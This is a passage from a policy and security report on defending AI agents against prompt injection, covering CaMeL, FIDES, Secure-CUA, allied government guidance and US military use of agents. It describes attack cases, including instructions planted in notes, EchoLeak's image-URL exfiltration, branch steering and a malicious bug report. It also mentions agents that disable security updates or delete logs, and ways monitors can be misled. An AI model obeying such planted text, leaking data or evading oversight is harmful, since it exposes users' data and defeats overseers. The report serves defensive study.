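The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, which divides the work between a privileged model that plans the task and never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model that reads that content but has no tools. Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL closes a gap in that proposal in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

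In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's e-mail address and the document's name.

The privileged model sees this request but not the notes, so nothing in the notes can influence the program it writes to carry out the request. This short program, in a restricted form of Python, fetches the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.

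When the program needs the address, it passes the notes to the quarantined model, which must return text in the form of an e-mail address. The program stores that text in a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives.

A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so the address and anything the program derives from it carry the notes' tags.

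Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A simple policy might always let the agent read notes but require the user's approval before it sends e-mail to an unknown address.

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes. The table shows what could happen if the attacker adds an instruction or replaces Bob's address.

| Design | Genuine notes | Added instruction to send other files | False address for Bob |
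|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | Sends the document to Bob | May send the other files | May send the document to the attacker |
| Two models, no policy | Sends the document to Bob | Sends only the requested document | May send the document to the attacker |
| CaMeL with the policy above | Sends it if Bob's address is known, otherwise asks | Sends only the requested document, or asks | Asks before sending to the unknown address |

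The false address gets past the two-model design because the program already included sending an e-mail, and the attacker changed only a value the program used. CaMeL's tags and policy catch the change, but the user may still have to make the final decision. If Bob is a new contact, his real address triggers the same question as the false one.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. The second is that the software enforces the chosen policy on every tool call. Neither part ensures that the extracted values are true or that the policy is sensible. Tool descriptions also count as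 trusted information, so a provider that rewrites one could still influence the plan.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove when agents with fixed plans are safe from leaks. The proofs compare the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks, but whose model never obeys planted text. The agent is secure only if, for any two possible values of a secret that an attacker can tell apart by using an injection, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart using the reference agent.

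For example, a user may want an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection obtains the calendar, the agent still passes the test, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the injection obtains a password reset code, the agent fails, because a meeting request would not have revealed it. The test can be lenient when the task lets outsiders check one guess at a secret. An agent that is tricked into revealing the whole secret then still passes, because an outsider could have told any two possible values apart by guessing one of them.

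Dongol's main theorem requires that, for any fixed plan, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the software withdraws every tool that planted text could cause the agent to misuse, and never gives those tools back. Withdrawing them later leaves a gap. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call and that the attacker can see the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

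The proofs also assume that every tool call goes through the checking software and that outsiders cannot write to any source labelled as trusted. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is therefore not a trusted source. The proofs do not cover malicious tools, several agents working together, or services whose replies depend on the agent's query, such as the Alibaba Cloud service described earlier. A system that blocks everything would also count as secure, so usefulness needs a separate test.

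### Which step of EchoLeak CaMeL would have blocked

With CaMeL, an employee's question to Copilot would have become a program that searched the mailbox and files, gave the results to the quarantined model and displayed its answer. The attacker's e-mail could not have added a search or a message to the program. But a fixed program alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, which sent data out in the web address of an image in the answer. The quarantined model could still have written that address.

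The policy could have blocked the last step, when the browser requests the image, if it treated displaying an outside image as sending data to the site that hosts it. The interpreter would then have removed the image, because the answer contained information from confidential files that the site had no permission to read. Dongol's proofs likewise assume that showing the user a reply has no effect that an attacker can observe, such as loading an image.

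Microsoft's *Information-flow control* similarly suggests treating links to hosts outside an approved list as public channels. That exception would have let EchoLeak through, because the Teams service it used was on the approved list. It would be safer not to load any image from an address written by a model. This is an inference from the two designs, as nobody appears to have tested CaMeL against EchoLeak.

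### Results and costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used in its hijacking tests, has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: an office, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Testers can also use it to measure how much a defence reduces an agent's ability to do ordinary work.

CaMeL's developers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" the benchmark. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran their published code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *SecureClaw* presents a competing design, which completed 59, and had to adapt CaMeL to its own set-up, so this may not be CaMeL's best result.

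In the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, giving each agent CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The researchers had set no policies, so the fixed programs alone produced the reduction. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, evidently because better planners are less likely to need steps they did not foresee.

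CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

Microsoft's design, FIDES, lets the agent choose each step as it works. The planning model receives trusted data directly, but the software replaces untrusted data with placeholders. If the plan depends on whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, a quarantined model can answer yes or no. An attacker may be able to change that answer, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction.

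*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested FIDES with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with them. Adding the same policies to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but made it much less useful. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

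| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the lost work in every setting except travel, where the policies rarely blocked the ordinary agent and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the placeholders. A bank would still be unlikely to accept an assistant that fails at almost half of its tasks, although an organisation could reserve the design for agents that handle its most sensitive data.

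### Simpler limits

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", discussed in Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), needs no special interpreter. An agent may have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three requires human supervision. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also includes actions such as deleting files. An organisation can apply it in an afternoon by listing what each agent can do. But the rule allows an agent to read strangers' text and make changes outside sensitive systems, and a planted instruction could do damage there too.

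Another option is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything, without using CaMeL's tags. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends this but adds that such agents need further controls. One reason, according to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), is that if the plan is to answer an e-mail, the e-mail can still influence the text of the reply. The reply might then contain confidential data or a new injection aimed at a colleague.

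A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. It suits coding agents because a malicious package inside the sandbox cannot read keys stored outside it. It gives less protection to an office assistant, which needs access to the real mailbox. Limiting outgoing connections to a few addresses can stop stolen data from leaving, unless an approved service forwards it, as in EchoLeak.

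Kim and colleagues note that coding agents such as Codex and GitHub Copilot already ask for human approval before writing files or running commands. Users may approve requests out of habit, as they already do with package installations. Many also lack the knowledge to judge a request and may refuse harmless actions. An "allow always" button reduces the number of requests, but later injections can then use the standing permission. Even experts can be fooled, and Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing e-mail while jet-lagged.

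Protection also depends on exactly what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. The agent follows a planted instruction and uses this permission to send private data first, so the software then blocks Alice's reply. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the software blocks the private data instead.

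### Agents that use a screen

An agent that works by clicking on a screen is harder to plan for, because a click at a certain position might open a message or delete it, whereas the command "send e-mail" always means the same thing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with many branches before it saw the screen. These programs averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks.

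The researchers report that this design kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance while using 1.88 times as many tokens. For the 57 per cent figure, a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28 per cent. An attacker could still make the agent take a harmful branch of its program. For example, if the program included a step to close any cookie notice, an advertisement that imitated one could lead the agent to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and the cross-checks they tried did not reliably prevent it.

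In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could make the same kind of agent click in the wrong place without changing which branch of the program ran. The program told the agent to upvote a particular post, but altered content on the page made the vision model return the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs.

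Secure-CUA covers untrusted parts of the screen with labelled blanks before passing it to the models that plan actions and locate where to click. It writes a short new program for each step, and a separate model reads the hidden parts when the program needs a value from them. On 400 web tasks without attacks, Secure-CUA completed 53.55 per cent, compared with 55.12 per cent for an undefended agent and 13.17 per cent for the CaMeL version. The CaMeL version used an older planning model, GPT-5, which may explain part of the gap. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the undefended agent.

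This suggests that much of CaMeL's disadvantage comes from having to plan the whole task in advance. The evidence for Secure-CUA's security is a formal argument rather than a test against attackers, and it assumes that the system labels all untrusted content correctly. In the experiment, people wrote the labelling rules by hand and treated everything from the website's developer as trusted. A state that can give orders to the company running the site could therefore put instructions in the part of the screen that the system leaves visible.

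### Early use in products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent can read the file, but FIDES then marks the session as private and either blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

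Microsoft and GitHub have also built a test version for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. The labels can prevent accidental leaks too. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose assistant has read a sales preview from Priya and a question about it from Marco. Only people allowed to read both e-mails may read an answer based on them:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The assistant therefore cannot send the answer to Marco without Alex's approval.

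Google's Chrome browser checks its agent's actions with a separate model that Google calls "partially inspired" by CaMeL. According to Google, this model receives only information about each proposed action, not the web page, and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. Chrome does not offer CaMeL's guarantee, because the planning model still reads the page and the veto depends on another model's judgement. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that it asks the user to confirm some actions.

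These products are exceptions. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found that none used information-flow control. All three coding agents in the group relied on human approval.

### False data, difficult policies and changing plans

None of these designs can verify that a value is true, so CaMeL could still put a false account number from a supplier's e-mail into a payment the user requested. Costa and colleagues suggest that stricter policies could require the values in a tool call to come from trusted sources. This works for payments, where the organisation has the supplier's account on file, but not for a summary of outside news, where every source is untrusted.

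Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, a burden CaMeL's developers acknowledge. Mistakes are easy to make. In Agent Framework, if a developer forgets to label a tool, its data counts as trusted and public. Labels can also become too restrictive, because one untrusted document can cause everything the agent does afterwards to count as untrusted. Microsoft's answer is to have tool providers supply labels and policies with their tools, which saves customers work but requires them to trust the providers.

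Because a state may be unable to break the rules directly, it has good reason to attack the labels. GitHub's MCP server labels files from private repositories as trusted. Public contributors cannot write to those repositories, but a bribed employee or an intruder using a contractor's account can. An organisation that expects such an attacker should label fewer sources as trusted, even though its agents will then complete less work or ask for approval more often.

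Some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. An agent asked to deal with today's to-do list has to read the list before it can plan its steps. Costa and colleagues found that the correct steps depended on what the agent read in only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in about 43 per cent of its Slack tasks and 44 per cent of its banking tasks. FIDES and Secure-CUA can handle some of these tasks by planning in stages and limiting what each answer can influence. Neither would let an agent carry out arbitrary instructions from a document, because the software cannot distinguish a colleague's instructions from an attacker's. For tasks that require this, an organisation can have the agent propose the steps and let a person turn them into a new request, or run the agent in a sandbox with no secrets and no way to send anything out.

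## Allied security guidance and government use of agents

An organisation can avoid many of these trade-offs by keeping its agents away from sensitive work. ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies recommend this in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 30 April 2026 (1 May in Australia). The partners are the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and the American agencies CISA and the NSA. The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes.

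| Class of risk | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker poses as the agent | An e-mail assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is unsafe from the start | The software checks a support agent's permissions only at start-up, and an intruder exploits the old approval |
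| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | A fault in one component spreads to others | Agents accept another agent's invented output as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct which agent decided what | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

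Several of these failures can happen without an attacker. They can still make an attack harder to notice, because an organisation whose agents often misbehave may mistake a hijacked agent for another malfunction.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' firmest advice is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing before giving it to an agent. Limiting agents' access and tasks protects against a state better than any filter, because an intelligence service gains little from hijacking an agent that can't reach the data or systems the service wants.

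The limit to low-risk tasks is in tension with the guidance's opening, where the agencies acknowledge that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. In its press release, NSA (2026) encourages defence organisations that use agents to adopt the recommended measures. The agencies also recommend that both a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk tasks. The limit makes most sense as a default for now. The agencies' conclusion supports this reading, because they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards and tests mature.

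The guidance does not define a sensitive task, and the sensitivity of the source data can be a misleading guide. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gives a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system can read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, each properly protected. When a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system combines these sources into an assessment of military weaknesses that no single document contained. An organisation therefore has to consider what an agent could infer from the data as well as what it can read.

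### Measures that matter most against a state

The guidance lists more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. It refers to "malicious actors" in general and, unlike RAND's scale, does not match protections to grades of attacker. An organisation that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service has to decide for itself which measures to prioritise, and five stand out.

The first is the register of agents and their keys described earlier. The organisation should regularly compare it with the agents that are running, which can expose any started by an intruder. The agencies recommend a similar register for components from outside suppliers and refer buyers to software bills of materials, which list a product's components. A complete list would have shown the malicious dependency in the PromptMink toolkit.

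An organisation should also restrict agents to approved versions of approved tools and check them regularly. This works best for software the organisation runs on its own machines, since providers can change online tools after approval.

Agents should have no write access to logs, so the surrounding software has to keep the records. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore want a person to review any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it. A spy who hopes to stay for years has more reason than a thief to delete them. Protected logs can still mislead even when every entry is accurate, as in the procurement scenario.

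The agencies want people to approve high-stakes steps, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which steps these are. This matters because, as Hayum and colleagues explain, an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval creates only "an illusion of oversight".

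Finally, organisations should rehearse how they would detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent. The agencies recommend being able to return to an earlier version known to be good. Rehearsals should also cover the agent's memory.

Some of the other advice is weaker. The agencies write that controls on inputs, including prompt injection filters, only "partially mitigate" many common risks. A second agent that checks new tasks against policy can also be misled. Reputation scores, which lower trust in an agent after suspicious behaviour, could even favour a patient state whose agent behaves perfectly for a year.

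The guidance also doesn't cover what a supplier's own government could order the supplier to do. China's warning about Claude Code did concern a foreign supplier, but it was not a general policy on agents.

### Agents in the US armed forces

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is adopting AI quickly. Over 1.7 million of its more than three million personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first nine months, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The platform's versions of ChatGPT and Grok may handle controlled unclassified information, which the government protects even though it is not secret. However, someone who only asks a chatbot to draft a text is not using an agent.

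Defence personnel have also deployed over half a million custom agents, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. Google supplies the software for building these agents and benefits from a high count. Some may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions. But even a tenth of that number would be hard to keep on a register, because someone has to know what each agent can access.

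Army Cyber Command began developing agents in April, the month the guidance appeared. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that it is using them to run, defend and attack networks. The agents first practised in a sandbox, and people check their work and retrain them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The command plans to loosen the limits on the agents step by step. This follows the agencies' advice to deploy agents gradually, but not their advice to limit them to low-risk tasks.

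The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none of the agents had "strayed". This is an encouraging sign about their ordinary behaviour under supervision, but it is not evidence that they would resist text planted by an attacker.

The Army also wants agents that respond to intrusions before a human operator has to act. It received 108 submissions for this programme, Project Griffin, and planned to give contracts to two companies. It is still deciding which actions the agents may take. Like other security agents, they will have to read text from attackers, so an intruder could try to make one shut down a healthy system. The Army could limit this danger by starting with actions it can quickly reverse.

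The US military has already used AI agents to support a war. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of the war with Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). The command used Palantir's Maven system, including a product that coordinates AI agents. One tool summarised diplomatic cables about bases and overflight rights. Specialists had 24 hours to produce a first version of each tool. About half the tools are still in use. These details come from a single interview with one official.

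A one-day deadline leaves little time to test a tool against planted text. A misleading summary of a cable could lead a planner to route aircraft badly. A cable is harder to tamper with than a web page, but it may quote foreign officials or documents.

Intelligence agencies disclose less about their use of agents. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood expect intelligence teams to want agents that can read both classified files and the open internet. Such an agent would meet two of Willison's three conditions for data theft, so its safety would depend on blocking every channel through which it could send data out. The brief also reports that the Department of Energy is preparing classified datasets for scientific agents.

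There appear to be no public reports of a compromised agent in any of these programmes. Nothing published about the suspected ARTEX breaches of US agencies suggests that the intruders hijacked an agency's own agent.

### The case for faster adoption

Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, reports large time savings from two agents his Army team built. One, built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber security task from 100 hours to 15. The other cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures do not measure how often the agents made mistakes.

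A stronger argument for using agents is that attackers will use them whatever defenders do. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says the Army "can't shy away" from the technology because of potential fears. A defender who needs a person's approval at every step may respond too late to intrusions as fast as some of those with ARTEX.

Crovitz and colleagues point out that human approval slows agents down and can be prohibitively expensive. They favour having a small, trusted model monitor a more capable agent and pass suspicious actions to a person. This would let people concentrate on fewer decisions, but an attacker could try to mislead the monitoring model too.

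The case for using agents is strongest for defensive work that an organisation can undo, such as isolating a computer for ten minutes. It is weakest for agents that have access to secrets and also read text from outsiders, because an organisation cannot undo a leak to a foreign intelligence service the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup.

### What came of the US request for comments

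On 8 January 2026, the US government published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* from CAISI, the NIST centre that had tested agent hijacking. CAISI asked about threats to agents, security practices, and ways to assess an agent's security and to limit or monitor the environment it runs in, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*.

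The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026) counts over 80 substantive replies. Most respondents wanted NIST to extend its existing security standards instead of creating a separate system for agents. Many considered indirect prompt injection the main threat and wanted at least one fixed control outside the model, as in CaMeL. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance, and one warned that rules written for the largest companies could shut out small developers.

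The official *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents also thought that basic cyber security principles still apply but need adapting. This supports the middle position in the dispute over whether agents' weaknesses are old or new, although companies that sell agents or security products wrote many of the replies.

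More detailed documents followed in October. By then, a presidential order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST set out ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), these include minimal, temporary permissions and a record that the agent cannot alter. The principles grew out of a separate consultation that received more than 600 responses. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

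NIST, the NSA and CISA also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents escape their operators' controls, mainly during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the term "control incident" covers only actions that nobody instructed. The agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so an attack by a state would normally count as an ordinary cyber security incident.

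The distinction is logical but hard to apply in the first hours, when investigators may not know whether the agent went wrong by itself, so an organisation needs one response plan that covers both cases. Anthropic had warned in its reply to CAISI's request that existing incident rules do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, and Microsoft had made the same point.

The most practical document, an agreed list of security controls for AI agents, is still missing. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US government systems, to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the agent versions as proposals and offers an outline only for predictive AI. A military unit building an agent today can find plenty of principles, but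 it can't yet check its agent against these controls.

### Where three policy institutes differ

Two of the replies came from Washington research institutes, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). The America First Policy Institute published its brief ten weeks after the deadline and cited the request. All three present better security as a way to enable wider use of agents.

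| | CNAS | FDD | America First Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Agents that nobody can fully test, and contact with unknown agents | Russia, China and Iran manipulating federal agents | China poisoning models during training, and agent hijacking |
| Main proposals | Standards for agents' identities, and tests against attackers who adapt | Updated NIST standards, a national testing capability and a list of each AI product's components | Security standards for AI developers and for organisations that use agents |
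| Use of compulsion | Mostly voluntary standards | Conditions on federal purchases | Conditions on military contracts and a legal minimum for large developers |
| Human oversight | A last line of defence, with checkpoints set by default | A complement to designs that rule out the worst outcomes | Too slow and costly to rely on alone |

The institute that argues hardest for rapid adoption also wants the strictest rules for developers. These positions are consistent because a ministry cannot inspect a model's training data and has to rely on whoever trained it. FDD puts more of the responsibility on the agencies that buy agents. CNAS concentrates on problems that no single buyer can solve, such as how one agent can learn who built another. CNAS also suggests that providers keep records of agents' behaviour for at least 30 days, a minimum that may be too short to trace a poisoned memory.

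FDD's most useful proposal is that an agency start with the outcomes it cannot accept and remove every path to them. An agency that must never reveal its informants would give no AI agent access to their names, so it would not have to predict how an attacker might ask for them. The method comes from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory. Because it does not depend on the attacker's skill, it is well suited to defending against a state. FDD acknowledges that the method works only for dangers the agency can define in advance.

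The institutes' evidence about states is less convincing. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites BRICKSTORM, a Chinese backdoor, when it discusses hidden triggers in AI models. But BRICKSTORM was malware in ordinary business systems, so its discovery does not show that China has planted a backdoor in a model or an agent. FDD also says Iran has exploited weaknesses in AI systems but gives no example.

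Crovitz and colleagues cite a security researcher who reportedly put a backdoor into DeepSeek-R1 by planting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used for training. This is good evidence that a state could do the same, but it doesn't show that any state has. Their concern about insiders relies partly on the finding that over 40 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. Where people studied is not evidence of whom they work for, and the convicted Google engineer they mention stole technology rather than poisoning a model.

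### Government tests

Better tests could settle some of these disagreements. The allied agencies warn that gaps in current methods can make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. FDD wants US agencies to test each agent before approving it and again after any significant change to the model or its settings. The tests would cover prompt injection, misuse of tools, memory poisoning and attacks that move between agents. A national centre, probably working with the Department of Energy's laboratories, would help agencies that lack their own experts.

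DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has already created a programme, SABER, to build a team that tests AI-enabled battlefield systems by attacking them under realistic conditions. The programme focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles, so its results may not apply to an agent that reads e-mail. The Army also plans to automate exercises in which attackers and defenders test its networks together.

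The America First brief proposes that the NSA and CISA test AI developers' training systems by attacking them, with the companies' consent. The two agencies know classified methods that entrants in a public prize competition do not, so they could imitate a foreign intelligence service more realistically. They could test a ministry's agents in the same way, giving the attacking team the kind of stolen correspondence and supplier details that a real service might already hold.
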